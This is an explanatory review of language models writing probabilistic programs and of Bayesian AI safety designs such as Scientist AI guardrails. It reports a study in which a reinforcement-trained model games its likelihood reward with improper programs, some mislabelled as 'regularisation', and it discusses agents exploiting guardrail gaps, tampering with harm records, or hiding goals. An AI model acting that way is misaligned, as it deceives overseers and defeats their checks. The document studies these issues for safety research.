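*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called a Model Synthesis Architecture and tests it on short stories about sport. In one story, Peyton plays three tug-of-war matches, partnered in turn with Avery, Blake and Casey against the other two, and loses all three. The questions include how Peyton's strength would rank among 100 random athletes, and who would win if Peyton and Avery faced Blake and a newcomer, Gale.

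The system answers in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, translates each sentence into a line of code. The first result becomes `condition(lost({team1: ['peyton', 'avery'], team2: ['blake', 'casey'], match: 1}))`, although no function called `lost` exists yet.
2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that strength varies widely between athletes and that effort changes from match to match. It also lists which quantities depend on which. It does this eight times, scores the results and keeps the best.
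3. It turns the description into a complete program that defines `lost` and every other missing function. The system accepts the first program that runs.
4. Rejection sampling simulates tournaments until 1,000 of them match all three results, and the answers come from those 1,000.

A simplified program shows what the last step computes. Each athlete's strength is drawn from a standard normal distribution. In every match, effort adds a fresh random amount with half that standard deviation, and the team with the larger total wins. One simulated tournament in eight produces the three results in the story. In those tournaments, Peyton is stronger than about 20 of 100 random athletes on average. The other three are slightly above average, because each lost only when paired with Peyton. The same simulations give Blake and Gale a 71% chance of beating Peyton and Avery. The two answers are consistent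 because they come from one set of simulated athletes, whereas a language model that answers two questions separately can give conflicting answers.

### Agreement with people

Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 participants read stories that explained in detail how strength and effort decide a match. In the second, 80 participants read versions that left out most of this explanation. In the third, 20 participants read nine stories, each with an extra remark that someone else had invented, such as that an athlete had just taken an energy drink.

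The system's average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as two random halves of the participants agreed with each other. Overall, they were closer to people's answers than those Llama gave alone, with or without written reasoning. The gap was widest in the third experiment, but the two did about equally well on stories about biathlon. Llama alone often gave too much weight to surprising results. After one fluke defeat, it sometimes changed its answer about which athlete was stronger, even when all the other results supported the original answer.

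This is evidence that the system reasons somewhat as people do, but it does not measure accuracy, since Peyton has no true strength to compare with the system's estimates. Wong and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might do better both on their own and at writing the programs. The system also relied heavily on the sample programs in its prompt. According to one remark, Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, which weakened Kay's pulling from then on. The system often got such remarks wrong until the researchers supplied ready-made code for "before" and "after".

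To represent one remark as code, a language model wrote a program in which an athlete has a 5% chance of straining a muscle in any match and afterwards pulls with 70% of the usual strength. The model chose both figures without any data. A user can at least read and change them, which is impossible when a language model simply states an answer.

### Weighting a thousand drafts

When there are data, they can help to choose between programs. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asks a language model for many programs, runs inference on each, and averages their posteriors:

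p(z | x, t) ≈ Σ w_n p(z | x, m_n), with w_n proportional to p(x | m_n)

Here t is the user's description of the problem, x is the data, m_n is the nth program and z is the quantity of interest. Each program's weight is its marginal likelihood. The formula needs no separate prior over programs, because programs that the language model is more likely to write appear more often among the drafts and so count more often in the average. The language model is given the description and the format of the data, but not the data.

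In one of Domke's examples, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wants a forecast for tomorrow. Suppose there were only two drafts, both with flat priors:

| Draft | Chance of rain tomorrow | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Every day has the same chance of rain | 0.375 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| The chance depends on whether it rained the day before | 0.667 | 1 in 459,000 |

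The draft that takes yesterday into account gets 16 times the weight of the other, so the combined forecast is 0.65. A plain average would give 0.52.

Domke had Llama 3.3 write 1,024 programs for this problem. The plain average of their forecasts was 0.573 and the weighted average was 0.793. Nearly all the weight fell on one program, in which the tendency to rain carries over for several days. By the log-loss bound from the section on prior knowledge, exact weighting of 1,024 programs adds at most 10 bits of log loss compared with using the best one from the start.

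The wording of the description also affects the result, as it should. In another example, a coin has landed heads 14 times in 20, and the user says it came straight from the US mint. The two drafts that fitted the data best received a weight of about 0.036 each, and their priors put the chance of heads mostly between 0.45 and 0.55. Several hundred others had even narrower priors, mostly between 0.48 and 0.52. Each had a weight of only about 0.003, but together they influenced the final posterior more than the top two did. When the user said instead that the coin was bent, the final posterior was much wider.

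Domke found that the weighted average had no obvious advantage over the plain average on a problem about opinion polls and another about city temperatures. The hardest problem was to use yes-or-no tests to estimate how the density of gold varies along a rod. Of the 16,384 programs Llama wrote for it, only 192 worked with 30 test results and only 71 with 150. With the larger data set, the weighted average was clearly better than the plain one, but one program had almost all the weight.

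### Programs that run but are wrong

Marginal likelihood ranks the drafts against each other, so it can't show whether they are all poor. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues tests whether other checks can detect faulty programs. Its 200 faulty programs cover 14 kinds of error in ten model families, including regressions and models of counts, survival times and time series. The table shows how many each check caught.

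| Check | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% |
| Held-out log score alone, against the correct program | 59% |
| All checks that need no other program | 62% |
| The same, plus a simple classical regression for comparison | 68% |
| The same, plus a small library of standard models | 78% |
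| Predictive checks, diagnostics and the correct program's log score | 88% |

Unit tests, the usual way to test software, here checked that a program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right format. Xu and colleagues chose faulty programs that do all of this, so the tests' 0% detection rate follows from the design of the benchmark. The result still matters because coding agents commonly rely on such tests to decide when they have finished.

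Many of the faults also can't be found by reading the code. For example, a Poisson distribution is a sensible choice for the prompt "model the number of hospital admissions each day", and a reader would need the data to see that real admissions vary five times as much as the Poisson allows.

To see how often language models make such mistakes unprompted, Xu and colleagues gave nine models neutral descriptions of nine kinds of problem and collected 45 programs from each model. They had generated the data themselves, so they could compare every program's held-out log score with that of a correct program. Between 74% and 100% of each model's programs ran. Among those, the share that was misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Each percentage is based on at most 45 programs (Claude's 15% is about six out of 40), so the order of the models is uncertain. Newer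 models may do better.

### Repairing the programs

Xu and colleagues then asked the language models to correct faulty programs, with up to three attempts each. They varied the information the models received about the program. In one version, the feedback gave the results of the statistical checks in plain language, for example that the spread of the data lies far outside what the program predicts, but did not name the distribution to use instead.

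| Feedback | Planted faults repaired | Models' own faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 46% | 84% |
| Code review by another language model | not tested | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian modelling | not tested | 63% |
| Summary of the data, and "all unit tests pass" | not tested | 46% |
| Only a warning that the program may be wrong | 36% | 46% |
| "All unit tests pass" | 27% | 36% |

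The column for planted faults pools 228 repair attempts for each kind of feedback, and the last column pools 98 programs. The model was less likely to repair a program when told that the tests had passed than when given no information, plausibly because the message led it to leave the program alone.

Most results for single models rest on just 12 attempts. GPT-5.1 repaired four of 12 planted faults when given only a warning and 11 of 12 when given the statistical results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired nine when given only a warning, three when given a report that the unit tests had passed, and all 12 when given the statistical results. The pooled comparisons are more reliable, though the advantage of the statistical results over review by another language model is only about a dozen programs out of 98.

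Statistical feedback did not help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired all of its own faulty programs after a warning with no details, but only 71% when given the statistical results. A DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion weights repaired none of the planted faults, whatever feedback it received. Feedback that predictions are too narrow helps only if the model has already learned about alternatives such as the negative binomial distribution.

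### RefineStat

Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) tested *RefineStat* on language models of 7 or 8 billion weights, whose programs usually fail to run. RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. It rejects distributions that do not exist, wrong parameter names, variables used before the program defines them, and impossible values such as a negative standard deviation. The language model then rewrites only the rejected statement. Across five standard data sets, the share of programs that ran rose from about 10% to between 45% and 50%. Enforcing correct grammar alone raised it to 21%.

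Next, RefineStat runs each program and applies seven checks. Five assess the sampler, using measures such as R-hat and the number of divergent transitions. The other two test whether the software can reliably estimate the program's log score on left-out data. If fewer than five checks pass, the language model rewrites the likelihood, and if that repeatedly fails, it rewrites the prior. RefineStat returns the passing program with the highest estimated log score. The table gives those scores, summed over each data set, for RefineStat with a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and higher scores are better.

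| Data | Expert's program | RefineStat | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Ages and lengths of 27 dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcons, 1964–2003 | −112.6 | −114.3 | −133.3 |
| Deaths after infant heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | −35.0 |

The results are good for models this small, but a program can pass all seven checks and still describe the data badly. With two other small language models, RefineStat's programs for the falcon data passed every check but had a log score of −173, about 60 nats below the expert's. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that sampler diagnostics alone caught 6% of faults. A sampler can explore the posterior of a wrong model without difficulty. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that they left out posterior predictive checks, which often need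 human judgment. Those checks would be the obvious addition, since Xu and colleagues caught more than half of the faults with simple automatic ones.

### Likelihood hacking

A developer might train a language model to write programs with a high marginal likelihood. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can then learn to raise this likelihood without improving the programs' fit to the data.

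The simplest way to corrupt the score is to count a data point twice. Suppose a program predicts a measurement y with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1. The curve's height at its centre is 4.0, so a perfect prediction scores log 4.0, or 1.4 nats. If the program contains the same `observe` statement twice, it multiplies by the height twice, and the score doubles to 2.8 nats although the prediction has not changed. The posterior also becomes too narrow, because one measurement counts as two.

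Such a program breaks a condition that every real probability model satisfies. Let Z(y) be the marginal likelihood that the program reports when the data are y. Some data set has to occur, so the total over all possible data sets must be one:

∫ Z(y) dy = 1

With the doubled `observe`, the total is 2.8. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as any violation of this condition, even one that lowers the score. For example, observing the same fair coin toss twice gives each side a weight of 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

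Their main experiment used three coin tosses, which have only eight possible results, so they could estimate the total probability a program assigns by running it on all eight. They trained Qwen3, a model with 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning to write PyMC programs, with the log marginal likelihood as the reward. No probability exceeds one, so a proper program can't score above zero. In two training runs of fewer than 30 steps each, improper programs appeared in the samples by the fifth step. The highest scores reached the cap of 20 nats, equivalent to giving the observed tosses a "probability" of at least 485 million.

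Every program that scored above 3 nats used a PyMC command that adds an arbitrary number to the running score. Some also counted data twice, and a few named the added term "regularisation", after a legitimate statistical technique. The problem was still rare when training stopped. Only 64 of about 17,500 working programs in one run, and 42 of about 17,000 in the other, scored above zero. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so longer training would probably have produced more of it.

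One improper program could also distort an average like Domke's, because an extra 7 nats multiplies its weight by about 1,100. Domke's language model was not trained to raise the score, but programs can still break the condition by accident. Domke points out that when a Stan program declares a bell curve centered at zero and restricts it to positive values, Stan does not rescale the remaining half. The total probability is then one half, which lowers a good program's score by 0.69 nats.

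### The restricted language

Karwowski and colleagues prevent likelihood hacking with a small language that has three restrictions:

- A program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use its value before doing so.
- It can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
- It can't add two densities together, which would produce a "distribution" with a total of two.

They prove that every program in this language satisfies the condition. With two data points, for example, the reported marginal likelihood has the form q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁). Integrating q(y₂ | y₁) over y₂ gives one for any y₁, and integrating the remaining q(y₁) over y₁ also gives one. The score is therefore a true log score, so a program can raise it on average only by fitting the data better.

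SafeStan applies similar rules to Stan programs before they run. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 721 (62%) could be written in SafeStan with no changes or only mechanical ones. Many of the rest used improper priors, such as a flat prior over the entire number line, which can't add up to one. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that replacing these with very wide proper priors, and adding a command for mixtures of distributions, would raise the share to about 80%. A similar checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits they had collected. It can't catch every exploit, however, because a Python program can alter its own components while it runs.

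The theorem concerns the exact value of Z(y), which software usually has to estimate. SafeStan doesn't prevent a program from gaining a high reward by causing a numerical overflow, or by having a posterior on which the inference algorithm fails in a way that raises the reward. A program can also satisfy the rules when its model is wrong. For example, a Poisson model of overdispersed admissions would pass because it is a proper distribution. So would a program that gives nearly all its probability to the data already observed, which is a reason to score programs on new data, as the formal version of the set-up does.

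### Cheap drafts and expensive inference

Language models can now draft ordinary statistical models with very little time and computing power. Domke's 1,024 drafts took 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. However, most of the evidence comes from small problems with well-known solutions. A model like NET-VISA, with its travel times and 14 types of wave, is much harder to write, and none of these experiments included anything comparable.

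Language models make it easy to draft many programs, but each draft has its own posterior to infer, and each round of repairs adds more inference. Domke considers the method practical only for relatively small problems. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their third experiment because the invented remarks described unlikely events, which rejection sampling rarely reproduces. Xu and colleagues left mixture models and Bayesian neural networks out of their main results because the sampler failed even on the correct programs. For such models, their checks can't distinguish a bad program from a good one on which inference failed, so including them would raise the 2% false-alarm rate.

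A language model might also help with inference by writing custom proposals of the kind that Gen accepts. This would be safer to delegate than writing the model, because a poor proposal slows inference but does not change the answer, as a poor model does.

Generating more drafts does not remove errors that they all share. Suppose one draft in a hundred describes hospital admissions with a negative binomial distribution and the rest use a Poisson. After 100 days of data, a single negative binomial draft would receive nearly all the weight and correct the forecast. However, a 95% chance of including one requires 299 drafts, and inference has to run on all of them. If the language model never uses the negative binomial, a thousand drafts give the same overconfident forecast as one. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this lack of variety. Their system gave almost the same answers whether or not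 a story included an explanation of how the sport worked, while people's answers differed more.

A program can fit the data well and still be wrong about cause and effect. In hospital records, patients who took a drug may have recovered more often because the drug works, or because doctors gave it mainly to healthier patients. Programs that encode these two explanations can fit the records equally well, as Xu and colleagues point out for causal structure in general, in which case neither marginal likelihood nor a held-out score can distinguish them. The programs give different predictions of what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and finding out which is right requires a randomised trial or knowledge of how the doctors chose their patients.

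## Safety designs that rest on Bayesian beliefs

Some researchers want to use Bayesian beliefs to control AI systems' actions as well as to make their forecasts reliable. Stuart Russell proposes building the whole system from probabilistic programs. Guaranteed Safe AI would check actions against an explicit model of the world. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate how likely another system's actions are to cause harm and block the risky ones.

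### Russell's well-founded AI

In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell calls an AI system "well-founded" if people can understand rigorously how it works and what it knows, wants and will do. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, his project combines probabilistic programming languages, a theory of assembling an agent from components, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property.

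Russell argues that a general-purpose system has to know things and reason with them. His example is the gravitational-wave observatory, whose inventors relied on physics because they had no collection of earlier ones to learn from. If a system stores such knowledge as a program, people can read and correct it, as they can with NET-VISA. But NET-VISA covers one narrow subject, and a general system would need a far larger program, much of it probably learned automatically. Nobody has shown that people could still inspect such a program usefully.

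A system can also hold Bayesian beliefs about its objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that a machine should be uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from behaviour. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +1 to its user and a 40% chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 0.6 because the user will stop the action if it is bad. A machine that maximises expected value for its user will therefore ask.

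This incentive depends on calibration, because an overconfident machine would stop asking too soon. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good and the user misjudges 5% of actions, acting at once is worth 0.98 and asking is worth only 0.94.

Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from the project, published in 2023 and 2024. One is about inference in probabilistic programs, and another is about how a neural network plans ahead in chess. None presents a general-purpose system of the kind Russell describes.

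### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Russell and Bengio, proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe its three parts:

- The **world model** predicts what will happen. It can be a distribution over several hypotheses.
- The **safety specification** defines which states of the world are unacceptable.
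- The **verifier** is a procedure that checks whether an action, or a rule for choosing actions, violates the specification.

A probabilistic program is a natural way to write the world model, because it assigns probabilities to outcomes and both people and software can analyse its code. Suppose an AI system controls a dam that can cope with annual rainfall up to four standard deviations above average. The world model draws each year's rainfall from a bell curve, and the specification allows at most one overflow in 10,000 years. The verifier can prove that the dam meets the specification, because only about one draw in 32,000 from a bell curve is more than four standard deviations above average.

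But the proof applies only to the program, and real rainfall may have heavier tails. If it follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the dam will overflow about once in 324 years. Verification rules out errors in the reasoning from the model to the conclusion, but not errors in the model itself.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's design is meant to remove goals from the most capable part of the system. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that two features of current training could each produce a system that pursues goals its developers never chose. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their effects, for example on the people who rate them.

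Scientist AI has four main parts:

1. A labelling step separates facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the training data record that this site said so on a certain date. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a separate unknown.
2. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of any statement, given those data. It has no memory between questions.
3. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. Averaging over several such explanations can improve a forecast. Bengio has worked on GFlowNets, which sample explanations in this way.
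4. The scaffold is ordinary code that decides what to do with the forecasts. It includes a guardrail, which blocks an action if the Predictor estimates that it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The Predictor must also learn without any reward for the effects of its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded the Predictor when its published forecasts proved accurate, training would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it on a fixed set of past data, and forbid developers to choose between versions based on what happens after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people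 can audit.

### Judging an action by the worst plausible hypothesis

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a guardrail use the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives. A guardrail could instead use the posterior predictive probability of harm, which averages over all hypotheses, but this average can be far too low if the true hypothesis has little posterior weight.

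Their rule ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. It keeps a hypothesis if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the total posterior of all hypotheses ranked above it)

The guardrail then blocks an action if any of these hypotheses gives a harm probability above a chosen limit.

For example, an AI system in a hospital might propose combining two drugs when the highest allowed chance of harm is 5%. Four hypotheses about the combination each started with a prior of 0.25. The last three columns show which hypotheses the rule keeps.

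| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.60 | 0.1% | kept | kept | kept |
| Mild interaction | 0.30 | 0.5% | kept | kept | kept |
| Severe in some patients | 0.08 | 20% | dropped | kept | kept |
| Severe in most patients | 0.02 | 90% | dropped | dropped | kept |
| **Highest chance of harm among those kept** | | | 0.5% | 20% | 90% |
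| **Guaranteed chance of keeping the truth** | | | 60% | 80% | 96% |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is 3.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the combination. The cautious rule blocks it when α is 0.05 or 0.01.

The last row comes from a theorem. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true hypothesis, however long the system runs. As long as the rule keeps that hypothesis, the true chance of harm is never higher than the guardrail's estimate.

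The proof looks at the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies this reciprocal by p(z)/p*(z), where p* is the true hypothesis's forecast and p is the average forecast of all the hypotheses. If the truth generates z, the expected value of that factor is

Σ p*(z) × p(z)/p*(z) = Σ p(z) ≤ 1

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a casino with fair or unfavourable odds, where the chance of ever having 100 times the starting sum is at most 1%. So the true hypothesis's posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. If α is smaller than a hundredth of that prior, the rule has at least a 99% chance of always keeping the true hypothesis, because the total in the brackets can't exceed 1.

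This argument doesn't require independent observations, which matters for an agent whose actions affect the data it sees. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which in the example is "severe in most patients". After enough data, that hypothesis's harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough.

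### What the caution costs

Suppose the posterior in the drug example is calibrated and the hospital faces 100 decisions like this one. Blocking all of them prevents about four harms but also blocks about 96 treatments that would have been harmless. This may be worthwhile if the harm is death, but not if it is a rash.

The rule becomes more cautious with a stronger guarantee or more hypotheses. A 99% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0025 with four equally likely hypotheses, and below about 0.00001 with 1,024. With that many hypotheses, the rule keeps very improbable ones until the data have almost ruled them out.

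A false hypothesis can stay plausible indefinitely if it makes correct predictions about every treatment tried so far and is wrong only in predicting that an untried combination is deadly. Data on other treatments can't count against it, so the system may keep avoiding a harmless combination. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the system.

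They tested the rule on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions. Each action's average reward depended on ten known features and ten unknown values, each 0 or 1, which gave 1,024 hypotheses. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, guardrails with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died.

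At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed about as well as the simple posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it in practice. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these values either, because with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses the guaranteed probability is above zero only when α is below 0.001.

Small risks also accumulate. One guardrail in the experiment was given the true hypothesis and rejected only actions with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying.

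A guardrail could reduce the downsides of caution by asking for help. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes giving harm estimates as ranges, so that a guardrail can deploy, abstain or defer, and describes this approach as complementary to Scientist AI. With α = 0.05, the range in the drug example is 0.1% to 20%. Because the 5% limit falls within this range, the system could refer the decision to a doctor.

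### The 2026 safety theorem

The bound on harm assumes an exact posterior, but a real Predictor is a neural network that only approximates one. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability that training will by chance produce a network that hides certain dangers.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the exact posterior. The theorem uses two numbers:

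- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks start with random weights.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too.

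The safety case therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each one 100 critical messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

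They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the figure could be vastly different, because neural networks often make errors that share a cause. If one misconception about manipulation caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had it, R would be about 1%.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so nothing directly pushes training towards dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but training routinely produces abilities that practically no random network has, so the argument holds only if the comparison within each band removes that effect. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

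The paper also offers a simpler result that does not assume C is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses that posterior. The result does not cover Predictors whose training stops earlier, as all real training does.

### What the theorem leaves open

Both results measure harm by the exact posterior, which can itself be wrong. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. They also exclude:

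- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation;
- people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor;
- a prior or data set that someone designed to steer the forecasts;
- malicious questions;
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors that interact.

Even a guardrail with the exact posterior might not be safe enough, because it checks one action at a time. Suppose each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is within the limit for a single action, and these effects add up. The odds then rise by a factor of about 148, from one in a million to one in 6,700. The simpler result assumes that the total stays acceptable, and developers would have to check this assumption for each use.

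Another gap is that the Predictor might encode information that never appears in its output. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to write its assumptions as sentences, and the probabilities of those sentences affect the forecast. A hidden goal should therefore either appear in the explanations or cause inconsistent forecasts, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

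### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI. The experiment with exploding actions tested the guardrail rule using exact inference over 1,024 hypotheses, which is much easier than estimating probabilities for arbitrary statements in English. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also says the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, although LawZero could adapt one for experiments.

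A guardrail can also fail because of how another system uses its forecasts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that was about to file a dispute with a video platform when a forecasting tool returned a risk score of zero. The agent took this to mean that all the procedural conditions were met and went ahead with its original plan. The tool was not a Scientist AI, but a better-calibrated forecast could cause the same misunderstanding if it covered only some kinds of harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

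### When the true hypothesis is missing

The 2024 bound requires the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues reply that, for independent data, the posterior will otherwise settle on the closest hypotheses available, as it does in any misspecified model. But the closest hypothesis overall may be badly wrong about rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 cases and a hypothesis puts the rate at once in a million, this error adds only 0.0085 bits to its log loss per case. The posterior will come to favor that hypothesis over one that is right about disasters if it predicts ordinary events better by just 0.01 bits per case.

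The 2026 paper instead includes programs of any length among its hypotheses, which can express every known scientific model, and gives shorter programs higher priors. This makes the hypotheses more likely to include the truth, but it weakens the 2024 bound. A program of 1,000 bits might have a prior of about 2^−1000, or 10^−301. α would have to be smaller still to guarantee keeping that program, and the guardrail would then have to consider almost every hypothesis, including absurd ones that predict disaster from any action.

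Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that partial explanations might help, much as people can imagine ways a plan could go wrong without having a complete theory of the world. They listed this as an open problem.

### Who defines harm

Each guardrail needs a definition of harm, but people disagree about what counts as harmful. Bengio replies that a system can hold several interpretations of a written rule at once, each with a probability. If an action is harmful under a plausible interpretation, its estimated risk rises. The 2026 paper adds that the definition need not be perfect, because developers use it only in the guardrail and never train the Predictor to satisfy it.

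The agent under supervision may still learn to exploit gaps in the definition or errors in the estimate. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries 1,000 variants of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

Records of harm can mislead the system too. As long as the recording process works, the hypotheses "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make identical predictions, so the system can't tell from data which is right. The 2024 paper proposes making α small enough to keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the "harm occurred" hypothesis, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

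### Approximate inference and simple ensembles

Approximate inference is a particular problem for the cautious rule because the rule depends on improbable hypotheses. Variational inference and sampling can both miss minor peaks of the posterior. It takes about 1,200 independent samples to have a 95% chance of finding a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.0025. If language models write the hypotheses as programs, likelihood hacking could also give a bad hypothesis too much weight.

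Bengio and colleagues propose training networks to do the inference and to search specifically for plausible hypotheses that predict harm. They also recommend safety margins for approximation errors. The right size for these margins is unknown, and they list correcting for the errors as an open problem.

Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher who trained in Bayesian machine learning, has objected that simple ensembles may do as well. A developer could train several ordinary networks and block an action if any of them predicts harm. Deep ensembles have often matched or beaten more elaborate Bayesian approximations, so this is a serious alternative.

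An ensemble can also miss improbable hypotheses. Even if its members were random draws from the posterior, an ensemble of five would include the hypothesis "severe in some patients" only 34% of the time, while an ensemble of 50 would include it 98% of the time. Five samples from a Bayesian method would do no better. The Bayesian approach has an advantage only if it can search for dangerous hypotheses efficiently, and nobody has yet shown that it can do so on a large problem.

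Scientist AI also differs from an ensemble in how it learns. Several language models trained in the usual way might all tend to please their users, and averaging them would not remove that tendency. The labelling step and the ban on rewarding effects are meant to prevent such tendencies. Developers could apply both to an ensemble, so the case for them does not depend on accurate Bayesian inference.

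### Models of the physical world

Another objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody can write a sufficiently accurate world model for many important dangers. For example, whether a new molecule is poisonous depends on how it interacts with thousands of substances in the body, and many of those interactions have never been measured. A safety proof based on a simplified model of the body might miss the interaction that makes the molecule poisonous.

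Supporters can reply that the guarantees may be probabilistic and that a model can leave some quantities uncertain, as NET-VISA does. Yet NET-VISA missed more than a tenth of the events in its main test, even though the physics involved is well understood. The approach looks most promising for limited systems, such as a machine with known parts in a controlled setting. An AI system that can write to anyone on the internet would require a model of how people respond, which is much harder to verify.

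### Who funds the work

LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time it received a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, several times what it had raised before.

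The 2026 paper's acknowledgements also list Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving and ARIA, a British government research agency. In 2024 ARIA announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed around the ideas of Guaranteed Safe AI. Schmidt Sciences supports Russell's project through a fellowship he received in 2022. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, started in 2025 with £15 million for many kinds of alignment research, including probabilistic methods.
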